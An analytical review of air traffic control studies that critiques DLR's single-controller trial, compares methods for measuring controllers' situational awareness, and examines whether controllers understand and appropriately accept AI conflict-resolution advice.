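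The scripted problems differed too. In the team runs, simulated pilots sometimes read an instruction back wrongly or not at all, and the controller had to catch the mistake by ear. In the single-controller runs, the researchers replaced these errors with data-link failures, which the system marked on the aircraft's label. They judged that both added roughly the same workload, but the two may not have been equally dangerous, since a controller who misses a wrong readback can end up with an aircraft at a level he did not intend. If some of the six losses began this way, the teams had a harder test. It is also plausible that highlighting conflicts prevented losses, as Hunger and colleagues suggest, but the study cannot separate the two explanations.

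No simulator can log awareness directly, so the researchers looked for mistakes that a controller who was aware of the traffic would be unlikely to make. They chose deviations from the exit level agreed with the next sector. For example, if an aircraft that should leave at 33,000 feet is still at its entry level of 35,000 when it crosses the boundary, the controller may have forgotten it. In heavy traffic, teams apparently forgot 1.3 aircraft per run, while single controllers forgot 1.0.

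Runs with nobody in control produced 16 deviations in light traffic and 27 in heavy traffic. Compared with these runs, teams prevented 73% of deviations in light traffic and single controllers prevented 64%. In heavy traffic, the results were practically the same, at 63% for teams and 66% for single controllers.

The light-traffic result deserves more attention than it gets. Single controllers had about a third more deviations than teams. They also averaged 0.6 cases per run in which an aircraft that should have descended out of the sector left through its side instead, while teams had none. Hunger and colleagues consider these cases particularly critical because the neighboring sector may not know that the aircraft is coming. The difference was not statistically significant, but this analysis included only three team runs and five single-controller runs, because the software for coordinating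 with other sectors had failed in the rest, so even a serious decline could have escaped detection. Hunger and colleagues offer the sensible explanation that Attention Guidance did not highlight exit levels, whereas arranging them is the planner's main task in a team.

Exit levels measure how well the whole set-up delivers aircraft, but they are only weak evidence of what any one person knew. If a planner catches a forgotten aircraft, the team has done well, but the executive controller may have been no more aware than a controller working alone. Some deviations also began when a simulated pilot climbed more slowly than agreed.

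### Radio time and response times

The largest difference in the log is in radio time. Single controllers spoke to pilots for less than a minute per run, while teams in heavy traffic spoke for ten. Nearly all of this difference follows from the assumption about the data link. The data link may still save time by removing the speaking, because controllers who give instructions by voice usually have to enter them into the computer as well. But the radio figures are a poor basis for comparing total workload, because they leave out the time spent composing messages and the time two controllers spend talking to each other.

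The time controllers took to answer the workload prompt is also a weak measure of workload. They answered faster when they worked alone, but their average time was 7.3 seconds in both light and heavy traffic, even though they rated heavy traffic as significantly more work. Since the average did not change when traffic doubled, response time is unlikely to be a reliable guide to subtler differences. The researchers also excluded unanswered prompts, and controllers are most likely to ignore a prompt when they are busiest.

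The researchers compared 308 answers using a test that treats each one as independent, but the answers came from only a handful of people. If one controller always answers slowly, his answers resemble one another, so the 308 answers provide less evidence than 308 independent answers would. The test also loses the main benefit of having each controller work both ways, which is that each controller's results can be compared with his or her own.

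Response times in DLR's later study showed the opposite, but Hunger and Materne still found the concept promising, partly because extra traffic seemed to affect single controllers less. A 10% increase in traffic raised workload by 14% in teams and by 10% for single controllers. These growth rates are useful for planning, but a controller who is already close to his limit has less room for any increase.

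### Distance, fuel and cost

A shortcut inside one sector can make the whole flight longer, for example by sending an aircraft out of the sector at a point further from its destination. The researchers therefore extended each path to the destination airport before comparing distances. Single controllers made practically no difference to the distance flown, saving 21 nautical miles across all the flights in heavy traffic, or 0.04%, and adding 2 nautical miles in light traffic.

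The fuel differences are implausibly large for the changes in distance. Hunger and colleagues report that each aircraft burned 98 kilograms less in heavy traffic, when it flew about 0.2 miles less, and 140 kilograms more in light traffic, when it flew 0.1 miles more. A medium-sized airliner burns perhaps 5 or 6 kilograms per mile in cruise, so flying 0.2 miles less should save about 1 kilogram. The comparison was based on sideways changes to the route, and the researchers did not analyse climbs and descents. Something other than distance must account for most of the fuel difference, and the environmental benefit should not count in the concept's favour until someone explains what it is.

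Hunger and colleagues report a cost saving of 40%, which simple arithmetic roughly reproduces. If a team of two handles 60 aircraft an hour, that is 30 per controller. One controller working at 80% of the team's capacity handles 48, which is 60% more per person. To cover all 60 aircraft, a provider would need 1.25 single controllers instead of 2, a saving of 37.5%. Hunger and colleagues admit that the calculation is purely theoretical. Both members of a team deal with every aircraft, so neither actually handles 30, and the figure excludes the cost of the tools. Providers can also already save staff by merging sectors.

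### The controllers' own ratings

An earlier paper, *Lesson Learned* (Hunger, Christoffels and colleagues, 2024), reported what the same seven controllers thought of the tools. The controllers also answered questionnaires about awareness, workload and trust, and the later paper compares some of their answers with the log.

| | Log | Controllers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | About as many wrong exit levels as teams in heavy traffic, somewhat more in light traffic | Comparable in both set-ups |
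| Workload | Less radio time and faster answers to prompts when working alone | No significant difference during the runs, slightly higher afterwards for working alone |
| Trust | No logged measure | Questionnaire only |

The log and the controllers' ratings agree reasonably well on awareness but contradict each other on workload. Hunger and colleagues say this needs further investigation. In a later DLR paper, *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*, Böhm, Meier and colleagues suggest that the large number of new tools created work of its own. Controllers had to look at the heat map, listen for the sounds and decide whether to use the proposed paths, none of which takes up radio time. Unfamiliarity may have added to this work, since they had only a day of training. The ratings are unlikely to be simply wrong, because the controllers had done the job both ways and the log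 leaves out much of what they were rating.

### From "no negative influence" to "feasible"

Hunger and colleagues report "no negative influence" on safety, workload, awareness, efficiency or the environment, and conclude that the concept is feasible under nominal conditions. The workload claim requires preferring the log to the controllers' ratings, and the other claims depend largely on differences that were not statistically significant.

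A non-significant difference can mean that two set-ups perform alike or that the study was too small to tell them apart. To show that single controllers do no worse, researchers would have to say in advance how much worse would be acceptable and test against that margin. The paper gives no such margin. Its title, *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency*, treats a non-significant difference as an improvement. In the published peer review, one reviewer found the title "too philosophical", but Hunger and colleagues declined to change it. None of the four reviewers questioned the number of controllers.

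The runs rule out gross failure. If single controllers lost separation in half of all heavy runs, the chance of seven clean runs would be under 1%. But if they lost it in one run out of ten, which would be a terrible record for a real control centre, the chance would be 48%.

The traffic level also limits the conclusion. The researchers could not check their assumption that 80% would feel like full capacity in an unfamiliar sector, and they warn against extending the findings to full capacity. They also expect that unfamiliarity made performance worse. It probably did so in both set-ups, but it may also have exaggerated the tools' benefit, since a display that points out conflicts helps a newcomer more than someone who has known the sector's trouble spots for years.

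The focus on nominal conditions matters most for a controller who works alone. The scripts included sick passengers and failed messages, but the researchers did not analyse how well controllers handled the sick passengers, and they left those flights out of the comparisons of exit levels, distance and fuel. The support tools kept working throughout. Hunger and colleagues list failure of the support systems, weather, military activity and several single controllers working side by side as open issues. They also discuss the 2002 collision over Überlingen, where investigators identified the high workload of a controller working alone as one of the causes. They argue that a single controller would have better support than the one on duty that night, but this holds only while the support systems work.

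It is therefore fair to call the concept "feasible" in the sense that it passed a first test and is worth testing more rigorously, but the word is too strong if readers take it to mean that one controller can safely replace two.

### How much of this is evidence about AI

Hunger and colleagues describe the six tools as support that partly automates a controller's tasks. They do not say that any of the tools learns from data, and most could work with predicted flight paths and fixed rules. Apart from accepting conflict-free requests from other sectors, the tools mainly provide information or suggestions, and the controller still makes the decisions about aircraft. The study is good evidence on how to measure a new division of work, but only indirect evidence on how people work with AI.

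The AI comes in a later step. *The Automation Evolves in CWP* (2022), the concept paper behind the work, proposed introducing single-controller operation gradually. DLR has since built the digital controller, which itself issues instructions to aircraft. It handles the flights it can and leaves the rest to the human, so both work in the same sector and have to coordinate. Bruder (2024) announced a validation study with controllers for autumn 2025. According to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), humans and the digital controller together managed up to 25% more traffic than the sector's current maximum. DLR says elsewhere that they did so "safely and efficiently". Neither account reports how many controllers took part or how many losses of separation and wrong exit levels occurred, so the claim cannot yet be compared with the 2023 results.

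JARVIS, a European project on AI assistants for aviation, is at a similar point. The French civil aviation university ENAC and Airbus Defence and Space held the first real-time validation session for the project's controller assistant from 24 to 28 March 2025 (ENAC, 2025). The assistant helps controllers resolve conflicts. *Increasing the trustworthiness of AI in aviation*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, said the project would validate three prototypes during 2025 and aimed to provide evidence of better workflows by mid-2026. Neither source gives performance figures.

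Böhm and colleagues measured how people performed when working with a digital controller, but in a much simpler test. Four controllers and six other air traffic experts looked at a still picture of traffic, turned to a second display to deal with a request from the digital controller, and then looked back to find what had changed in the picture. Participants found 67% of the changes with one design of the second display and 63% with another, taking nearly 14 seconds on average with both. They found most of the changes when the request concerned a conflict, but only about half when it concerned a simple change of route. Böhm and colleagues did not test how many changes people would have noticed without the interruption, so the results cannot show how much the digital controller reduced their awareness.

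## Measuring situational awareness during and after a run

Wrong exit levels gave DLR only indirect evidence of controllers' awareness. Researchers can measure it more directly by asking controllers what they know or by recording where they look. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 earlier reviews, covering at least 477 studies, and identified 38 measurement tools, most of which have little evidence to support them.

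### Self-ratings

The cheapest method is a questionnaire after the run. The best known is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Controllers rate how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention they had available (the "supply"), and how well they understood what was going on. A typical question would be "How well did you understand the traffic situation?", with answers from 1 to 7. Researchers then calculate

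SART score = understanding + supply − demand.

This formula can mislead researchers testing automation. Suppose a controller works a busy sector by hand and rates her understanding 6, her supply of attention 5 and the demand on it 6, which gives a score of 5. She then supervises an AI that does the same work. She has lost track of several aircraft, so she lowers her understanding rating to 4, but she has plenty of attention to spare (6) and the job demands little of it (2). Her score rises to 8, although she knows less than before. Researchers who use SART should report the three ratings separately.

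Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, developed SASHA for controllers who work with automation. Its questionnaire is more specific to the job, with questions such as whether the controller felt ahead of the traffic or was surprised by a call from an aircraft. In another version of SASHA, an expert asks the controller questions during the run.

Questionnaires after a run don't disturb the work, but controllers can't report what they never noticed. They may also rate themselves higher because the run happened to go well. Most of the studies that Moens and colleagues cover found no significant correlation between SART scores and how accurately people answered factual questions about the situation. In one study, people with higher SART scores tended to answer fewer questions correctly but with more confidence. Self-ratings seem to measure confidence more than knowledge. Confidence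 is still worth measuring, because a supervisor who wrongly believes she understands the situation has little reason to check the AI.

### Questions with the simulation frozen

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) directly tests what controllers know. Researchers first interview experts about which decisions controllers make and what they need to know for each one, then write questions from the answers. During the run, they stop the simulation at a random moment and blank the screens. The controller might then have to say what level an aircraft is at, which aircraft are not following their clearances, and which pairs will lose separation in the next five minutes if nobody acts. The simulation then resumes, and the researchers mark the answers against the simulation's record.

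Moens and colleagues advise researchers not to freeze the simulation in the first three minutes, to space freezes three to six minutes apart, and to keep each freeze under two minutes, with about 10 to 15 questions. Participants should have three to five practice trials first so that the procedure doesn't distract them.

SAGAT blanks the screens, so controllers must answer from memory. A controller does not need to memorise a call sign that is always on the screen, as long as she knows where to find it. She may do badly on some questions because she has sensibly not memorised what she can look up. The marking is objective, but the questions depend on the judgement of the experts who helped to write them.

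None of the 11 studies that checked found that freezing the simulation harmed performance or raised workload, though some participants dislike it. Critics argue that the questions asked during a freeze may remind people of things they would otherwise have overlooked, which could change their awareness without visibly affecting their performance.

### Questions during live work

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the screens on so that participants don't have to answer from memory. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) used it in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The controllers' telephones rang, and they picked up when they had time. An experimenter then read out a question, such as "Which has the lower altitude, TWA799 or AAL957?", and started a timer. The controllers took almost 10 seconds to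 pick up and another 4 to answer.

Most people get the answer right because it is usually on the screen, so researchers score how quickly they answer the question. A controller who already knows the answer, or knows exactly where to look, answers faster than one who has to search. The time taken to pick up the phone is a rough guide to workload.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) lets controllers put off a question until things calm down, so researchers learn least about the busiest moments. Workload may also slow controllers' answers. Answering questions competes with the job, and six of 15 studies that used SPAM found that it harmed performance or raised workload.

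### Observers and eye trackers

An expert can rate a controller's awareness without interrupting, for example by marking from 1 to 5 how promptly he catches incorrect readbacks. But a controller who has noticed a problem and decided to wait looks much like one who hasn't noticed it. In healthcare, where most of these rating scales come from, ratings of awareness have often been less reliable than ratings of other skills.

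Eye trackers record which parts of the screen a controller looks at, in what order and for how long. A controller who hasn't looked at an aircraft for three minutes probably doesn't know its current level, but one who has looked at it may still not have understood that it is about to cross another aircraft's path. Eye tracking is therefore mainly evidence about perception, and *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* adds that it leaves out what people hear, which in air traffic control includes every radio call. Pupil size also varies with light and workload. In *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025) recorded pupils, blinks and gaze in 24 novices, partly to see whether these measures could be used to estimate workload. A change in the recording may therefore mean that the controller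 is busier rather than less aware.

The evidence that eye tracking measures awareness is mixed. In one review that Moens and colleagues summarise, ten studies compared such physiological measures with SAGAT or a variant, and four found a significant correlation with at least one eye-tracking measure. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) investigated whether brain recordings could replace freezes, which are impossible with real traffic.

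### How well the scores predict performance

If these tools measure something that matters, people with higher scores should perform better, and on average they do. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. An association of that size still leaves much of the variation in performance unexplained. A correlation of 0.3, for example, accounts for only 9% of the variation (0.3² = 0.09).

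One would expect awareness and results to be only loosely connected. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) points out that good awareness makes good decisions more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The connection should be looser still when automation does the work, because the supervisor's awareness then affects the result only when she has to intervene.

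*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) is the main comparison of SAGAT and SPAM. The two predicted performance about equally well, but SAGAT was more sensitive, meaning it more often detected a difference in awareness where researchers had expected one. SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that followed the procedure properly, compared with 64% for SPAM. These figures assume that the researchers' expectations were right, and published studies may have used better questions than most teams would write. Because Endsley invented SAGAT, Moens and colleagues raise the question of the review's independence, but they note that the underlying studies came from many different groups.

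Two experiments with simulated air traffic show how much can depend on the details. In 2008, researchers in California compared SART, SAGAT and SPAM in a simple simulator that the FAA had developed to screen applicants. The 21 participants had never controlled traffic. After three days of training, each completed a 20-minute run with each technique, on separate days. A new aircraft appeared every 30 seconds. For SPAM, participants heard six questions through headphones during the run. For SAGAT, they answered 15 questions at the end of the run, which was never frozen.

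| | SART | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in separation violations explained | 24% (supply rating only) | 12% | 37% |
| Variation in collisions explained | No clear relation | No clear relation | 19% |
| Instructions given per run | 215 | 216 | 202 |
| Aircraft that left correctly per run | 32.4 | 33.1 | 30.6 |
| Total time new aircraft waited for acceptance | 2,557 s | 2,491 s | 3,545 s |

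SPAM predicted safety best but disrupted the work most, with new aircraft waiting about 40% longer than in the other runs. Its lead over the other techniques in predicting violations was not statistically significant by itself. Among participants who reported high workload, slow answers no longer went with more violations, and the researchers suspected that these people had neglected the questions to keep up with the traffic. None of the techniques predicted delays.

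The comparison put SAGAT at a disadvantage. Its questions came at the end of a run, a departure from the procedure that can weaken the measure, and participants answered only 35% of them correctly. After training, participants still made about seven violations per run, so the results are weak evidence about professionals, who rarely make any.

Durso and colleagues did test professionals, 12 instructors who averaged almost 19 years in air traffic control. Each worked 30-minute scenarios, one with SART, one with SAGAT and one with SPAM. In the SAGAT and SPAM scenarios they answered six questions, three about the present, like the one about altitudes, and three about the future, such as "Will DAL423 and FDX279 be traffic for each other, yes or no?" At the end of each scenario, an expert counted the actions the controller still had to take to get every aircraft out of the sector. A low count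 meant the controller had worked efficiently.

Controllers who answered more of the SAGAT questions about the future left fewer actions undone, while those who answered more about the present left more undone. The four who did well only on the present had 24 actions left on average, and the two who did well only on the future had 8. Controllers who claimed a better understanding of the situation on SART also left more undone. Durso and colleagues suggest that some controllers concentrate on the present at the expense of the future.

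The cause could also run the other way. A controller who has fallen behind has more aircraft waiting for instructions, and may know their present levels well because he has to keep checking them. Together with a workload rating, the two kinds of SAGAT question explained 74% of the variation in the number of actions left, but a statistical procedure that selects the best-fitting measures will often produce a high figure from a sample as small as this one, which had 12 people. The finding is more useful as a warning that a team that asked only about the present might conclude that the less efficient controllers, or the less efficient system, had better awareness.

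The same instructors worked two scenarios in which the researchers had planted errors, such as a wrong readback or a pilot who didn't follow an instruction. They caught 50% of the errors when working alone and 54% with a partner. No awareness score predicted how many errors a controller would catch alone. This is the study's most worrying result for anyone who wants to know whether supervisors will catch an AI's mistakes, though each scenario had only four errors that counted, which makes any relationship hard to detect.

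### When questions become part of the system

In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) of Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) used questions to keep supervisors of automation thinking about the traffic. Roughly every 100 seconds, their tool displayed a yes-or-no question next to the radar screen, and the supervisor had 30 seconds to answer. Easy questions were about what was visible, such as whether a certain aircraft was a heavy type. Harder ones required projecting ahead, such as judging whether a conflict would become critical in about a given number of minutes. The tool kept a running count of right and wrong answers.

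Eight staff and students, none of them professional controllers, watched automation run a simplified sector where every aircraft flew at the same level. They answered either easier or harder questions as they watched. After 7 or 29 minutes the automation failed, an alarm sounded and they had to take over. After 29 minutes of supervising, their reported workload rose less at the takeover if they had been answering the harder questions. They didn't control the traffic measurably better, though, and nobody lost separation with either kind of question.

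Every run included questions, so the experiment can't show that asking them is better than not asking them. The alarm also announced the failure, so nobody had to detect it unaided. Kim and colleagues concluded that the tool was probably too distracting for operational use and might be more valuable in training.

The tool wasn't meant to measure awareness, and the number of correct answers was a poor guide to it, partly because participants found some of the harder questions unclear and guessed. But Kim and colleagues modelled their questions on ones that earlier researchers had used to measure awareness. If such questions keep a supervisor engaged, they will also do so in a validation study, which will then overestimate how aware she would be without them.

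An extra question may have little effect on a controller who is busy issuing clearances, but it may make someone who has watched an AI work faultlessly for half an hour more alert. Questions might therefore improve performance, and evidence that freezing the simulation doesn't harm performance can't rule this out.

In the earlier example of the AI with the outdated wind forecast, researchers might ask the controller which aircraft will need action in the next five minutes. If they ask just before the conflict becomes urgent, they practically tell her to look for one. Using two runs with different traffic avoids this. In one, researchers freeze the simulation soon after the conflict becomes visible, ask their questions and end the run. In the other, they ask nothing and time how long she takes to correct the error. They could also measure how much the questions help by giving them to only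 half of the controllers. If 9 out of 12 catch the error with questions and 4 out of 12 without, the lower figure better predicts performance in real service, unless the system will include the questions there too.

### Comparing a machine's awareness with a controller's

The European project AISA aimed to build a system that would track the traffic alongside the controller and detect what the controller had missed. *Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness* (Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues, 2022) describes the result. The system stores facts about aircraft and airspace in a knowledge graph, a database that also records how the facts are related. It applies rules based on expert knowledge to infer, for example, that an aircraft is climbing too slowly to reach its exit level in time. A machine-learning module predicts how close each pair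 of aircraft will come.

Twenty licensed controllers worked simulated traffic at skyguide, the Swiss air traffic provider. The scenarios included planted deviations, such as a pilot flying through the level he had been cleared to. The researchers picked 20 of the 80 main exercises at random, counted the situations that required awareness, and looked for lapses by the controllers and by the machine.

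| What had to be noticed | Situations | Controllers' lapses | Machine's lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures from a clearance | 458 | 18 (3.9%) | 0 |
| Aircraft due to move to the next sector | 307 | 4 (1.3%) | 0 |
| Aircraft making their first call | 533 | 4 (0.8%) | 0 |
| Routes affected by restricted airspace | 120 | 1 (0.8%) | 0 |
| Conflicts between aircraft | 78 | 16 (20.5%) | 10 (12.8%) |

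"Comparable" here means that the researchers could assess both sides on the same kinds of situation, although the two sides had different tasks. When an aircraft departed from its clearance, the controller had to correct it within 30 seconds, while the machine only had to produce a message. A controller who saw the deviation, judged it harmless and dealt with something more urgent first would count as having lapsed. In one scenario, the planted deviation didn't lead to a conflict. Because the count leaves out false alarms, a machine that constantly issued every possible warning would have a perfect record.

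The machine's error-free results come from tasks that consist largely of comparing recorded numbers, such as an aircraft's actual level with its cleared level. Computers do this well and don't get tired. Detecting conflicts requires prediction, which is closer to what controllers mean by "having the picture", and the machine missed about one in eight conflicts. CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness* nevertheless quotes the project's coordinator as saying "There were no lapses in situational awareness". Samardžić and colleagues attribute the ten misses to the machine-learning module, whose accuracy they treat as a separate matter. That helps engineers decide what to fix, but a controller who relied on the system would have missed the conflict whichever part was at fault.

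The results do support using such a system alongside controllers for routine checks. Whether it would make controllers more aware depends on how it presents the results of those checks. The project tried recorded spoken messages, and CORDIS reports that controllers generally disliked them because they expect only pilots to talk to them. Some also found the information came too early.

### How much awareness is enough

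Samardžić and colleagues agreed on their 30-second limit with an expert. Researchers have to set some such limit because awareness scores have no natural pass mark. A loss of separation is bad in any sector, but 75% correct answers may be excellent or alarming, depending on how hard the questions were and what they covered.

One solution, which Green and colleagues recommend for systems that are supposed to improve awareness, is to use objective measures to compare operators' awareness under the new system with their awareness under the old one. But supervisors and controllers need to know different things. A controller who works by hand knows an aircraft's heading because she assigned it, while a supervisor may not need to know it at all. Suppose the share of correct answers drops from 80% by hand to 65% under supervision. The drop may not matter if the lost answers are all about headings,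 but it matters very much if they are about which aircraft are going to conflict. The total is the same in both cases, which is a good reason to follow the advice of Moens and colleagues not to combine scores for perception, comprehension and projection.

Otherwise experts have to set the threshold. They could base it on the score below which controllers start to miss more failures. For example, 40 controllers might each answer five questions about future conflicts in one run and face a silent failure in another. If 18 of the 20 who answered at least four questions correctly caught the failure, but only 11 of the other 20 did, the experts would have a reason to require at least four correct answers.

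Few studies can recruit 40 controllers, and the relationship may not exist. Durso and colleagues found no relationship between awareness scores and the errors that controllers caught on their own. Until a team can show one for its own questions, it would be safer to base the pass/fail decision on the response to the planted failure and use awareness scores only for diagnosis.

### Whether awareness is one thing

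Some researchers doubt that situational awareness is a measurable state. One critic, whom Moens and colleagues quote, called it "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". The term can also lead to circular explanations, in which investigators say that a controller missed a conflict because he had lost awareness, and their evidence for the loss is that he missed the conflict. Such explanations can serve to blame the controller.

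Defenders can answer that probes avoid this circular reasoning. Researchers ask the question before anything has gone wrong and check the answer against the simulator's record, so they can find that a controller knew about a conflict and still failed to act. In both the 1999 and the 2008 experiments, awareness scores also helped predict performance after the researchers had accounted for workload.

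This reply convincingly shows that researchers can measure what a controller knows about particular aircraft at a particular moment. It doesn't show that this knowledge forms a single quantity that a person has more or less of, and the 1999 results suggest otherwise. Controllers who did well on questions about the present didn't reliably do well on questions about the future, and neither score predicted how many errors they would catch when working alone. For a validation study, measuring specific knowledge is usually enough. A team that wants to know whether supervisors can see conflicts coming can ask about conflicts and report the answers as awareness of conflicts rather than as situational awareness in general.

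Other critics accept that situational awareness exists but think it is spread across people, displays and software, so that no one person holds all of it. In their view, testing each person separately would miss what a planner and an executive controller know as a team.

The idea describes a control room well, but researchers need to apply it carefully when one partner is an AI. A controller and an AI may together have an excellent picture of the situation while both are working. If the AI fails, its share of that picture may disappear just as the controller has to take over, so researchers still need to find out how much she knows without it.

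## Testing whether operators understand the automation

A controller who is aware of the traffic situation may still misjudge the software that advises her. Researchers have tested operators' understanding of automation less carefully than their situation awareness, partly because people use "understanding" to mean at least four different things. Asking operators whether they understand the automation is the easiest test to run but the least informative.

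### Four meanings of understanding

In the earlier example, the tool advises a descent based on a standard rate, but the controller thinks the tool has allowed for a slow one. Researchers could test her understanding in four ways.

| Meaning | Test | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Saying one understands | She rates "I understand why the tool suggested this" from 1 to 6 | Self-report |
| Explaining a past action | She says why the tool expected the aircraft to be clear in time | Researchers can score it if they know the true reason |
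| Predicting the next action | Before the advice appears, she says what the tool will recommend for another aircraft | Researchers can score it against the advice that follows |
| Rejecting wrong advice | The tool recommends a descent that a slow aircraft can't complete in time, and she accepts or refuses it | Researchers can score it from the log |

Someone can pass one of these tests and fail another. The controller may sincerely give herself 6 out of 6 but be wrong about the rate of descent. After months of use, she may predict the tool's advice well without knowing why it gives that advice. She may refuse the bad descent because she sees that the aircraft is coming down slowly, without knowing about the tool's assumption.

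In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues describe three levels that resemble the last three rows. "Description" lets users understand how the system works, "prediction" lets them anticipate its results, and "prescription" lets them correct its errors. They wrote that their own project, ARTIMATION, could aim only at description.

### Self-ratings in ARTIMATION

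ARTIMATION tested whether explanations help controllers to understand advice on conflicts. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the best ones, and combines and alters them over many rounds. It looked for solutions without conflicts that kept paths short and needed few instructions. The 21 participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to leave for their first control centre. They saw the advice on three displays:

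- The "black box" showed only the proposed solution, with the instructions in order.
- The heat map also shaded the paths the algorithm had explored, green where they were safe and red where they led to a conflict.
- The storyboard went through the solution step by step and added an alternative, as well as what the controller would have to do if she waited until the last moment.

For each conflict, participants watched a 45-second video, studied the advice for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they would choose and filled in a questionnaire. They did not control live traffic, and Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, call this a low-fidelity simulation. It can show how people react to a display when they have one conflict to think about, but not whether they would have time to read an explanation in a busy sector.

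Participants rated their understanding higher with the black box than with the storyboard, and students rated theirs higher than the expert instructors did. The ratings probably partly measured how easy each display was to read and how willing people were to accept it. If they measured only understanding, the explanations would have reduced it, and students would have understood the algorithm better than the instructors.

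The researchers had merged two ratings, one for "The solution was easy to understand" and one for "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated". In their table, the black box was rated clearly easier to understand, with 4.6 out of 5 in easy conflicts against 3.7 for the heat map and 3.6 for the storyboard. But ratings for understanding why the solution was generated were almost identical on all three displays, at 4.2 to 4.3 in easy conflicts and 3.4 in hard ones. All twelve averages are multiples of one-ninth, so the table probably covers nine people and not all 21. In the text, Hurter and colleagues give separate averages for experts, which also favour the black box on understanding why. Neither set of figures suggests that the explanations gave people a better sense of the reasons.

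The experts may have judged their own understanding more accurately. In the debriefings, they said they were unsure which parameters the algorithm used. They also said they sometimes move several aircraft a little to avoid penalising one flight too heavily, whereas the algorithm tended to move fewer. A controller who notices this difference knows more about the algorithm than one who doesn't, but she may rate her own understanding lower.

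All 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because it was easy to understand and let them decide faster. There were signs of a more favourable reaction to the storyboard in their brain recordings, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Liking an explanation also doesn't show that an operator understands it.

Some participants, mostly students, said they doubted themselves when the advice didn't match their own solution. Participants drew their solutions after seeing the advice, so Hurter and colleagues could have tested how far this doubt went by including some bad advice and counting the participants who copied it. They report no such test.

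### Advice that matches a controller's own style

MAHALO, another European project, studied whether advice should resemble what the controller would have done, which researchers call strategic conformance. In an earlier project, MUFASA, 16 controllers received advice that was sometimes a disguised replay of their own past solutions. They accepted the replays more often than other advice and responded to them faster.

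In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report MAHALO's attempt to produce such advice with machine learning. Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, and 32 of them provided usable data. They had been in the job for an average of 21 years in Italy and 17 in Sweden.

The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand, meeting each of six traffic situations six times. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that did the routine work and recommended a turn whenever two aircraft were in conflict. The recommendation came from one of three models:

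- The personal model imitated the controller's own usual solution. The recorded conflicts were too few to train a reliable model for each person, so the researchers built these models from patterns they found in each controller's solutions.
- The group model was a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers.
- The optimised model learned by trial and error to keep aircraft separated with as little deviation as possible, and ignored what controllers preferred.

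The researchers also varied transparency. At the lowest level, the controller saw only a line with the recommended heading. At the middle level, a diagram showed which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict. The highest level added text explaining the solution, including the intended distance between the two aircraft. Each controller worked through all nine combinations of model and transparency in two conflicts. After each response, the simulation paused while the controller rated the advice.

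| | Most agreement | Least agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | Optimised | Personal and group |
| Italy, conflict B | Depended on transparency | Depended on transparency |
| Sweden, conflict A | Personal and optimised | Group |
| Sweden, conflict B | Personal and group | Optimised |

The source of the advice clearly affected how controllers responded, but personal advice did not always do best. One reason is that most controllers had solved the same conflict differently from one attempt to the next, so six attempts were not enough for the personal models to establish each controller's style. In Italy's conflict A, controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice was. Consistent with these ratings, they changed the target separation in the optimised advice by an average of 0.5 nautical miles, compared with 1.6 for the personal advice.

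The optimised advice also differed between the countries. It came early in Italy and aimed to keep the aircraft about 7 miles apart, while in Sweden it came more than a minute later and aimed for over 10 miles. Westin and colleagues therefore compared the separation each controller usually left with the optimised advice, and found that controllers whose habits were closer to the advice tended to respond to it more favourably. The evidence for this is moderate. If the researchers compared every measure in every condition, they made 84 comparisons, of which about four would be significant by chance. Eleven were significant, including one in the opposite direction.

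Transparency had no overall effect. Westin and colleagues suggest that the extra information helped controllers see whether they agreed with the advice. If seeing the intended separation raised agreement by 10 points among the half who liked it and lowered it by 10 among the half who disliked it, the average would stay the same even though the information affected everyone. In Italy's conflict B, more transparency raised agreement with group advice and lowered agreement with the other two kinds. This pattern was not significant in the other three cases, so it may be due to chance.

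Another, simpler reason for the ratings of understanding is that many controllers had little room to go higher on the six-point scale. They were rating the statement "I can understand why the system suggested that solution". In Sweden, the middle half of the ratings for personal advice already lay between 5 and 6 when controllers saw only a line. Professional controllers hardly need an explanation of a turn that separates two aircraft, especially after seeing the same conflict several times.

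These ratings also seem to reflect whether controllers agreed with the advice. In Italy's conflict A, all controllers saw the same optimised advice, and at the highest level of transparency they read the same explanation. Yet those who usually left a very different separation from the one advised said they understood the advice less well. They probably understood it but disliked it. MAHALO's research question, as given by CORDIS, lists understanding, trust and acceptance separately, but a rating scale could not distinguish between them.

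Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should help people decide whether advice suits the situation, even if they then accept less of it. This is a better conclusion than the one Cocchioni and colleagues draw from the two projects, that an effective system doesn't necessarily need to be transparent. They may be right about winning acceptance, but neither project tested what happens when the advice is wrong. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that MAHALO's controllers were reluctant to base decisions on the system's output without inspecting it first, and a validation team should welcome that reluctance.

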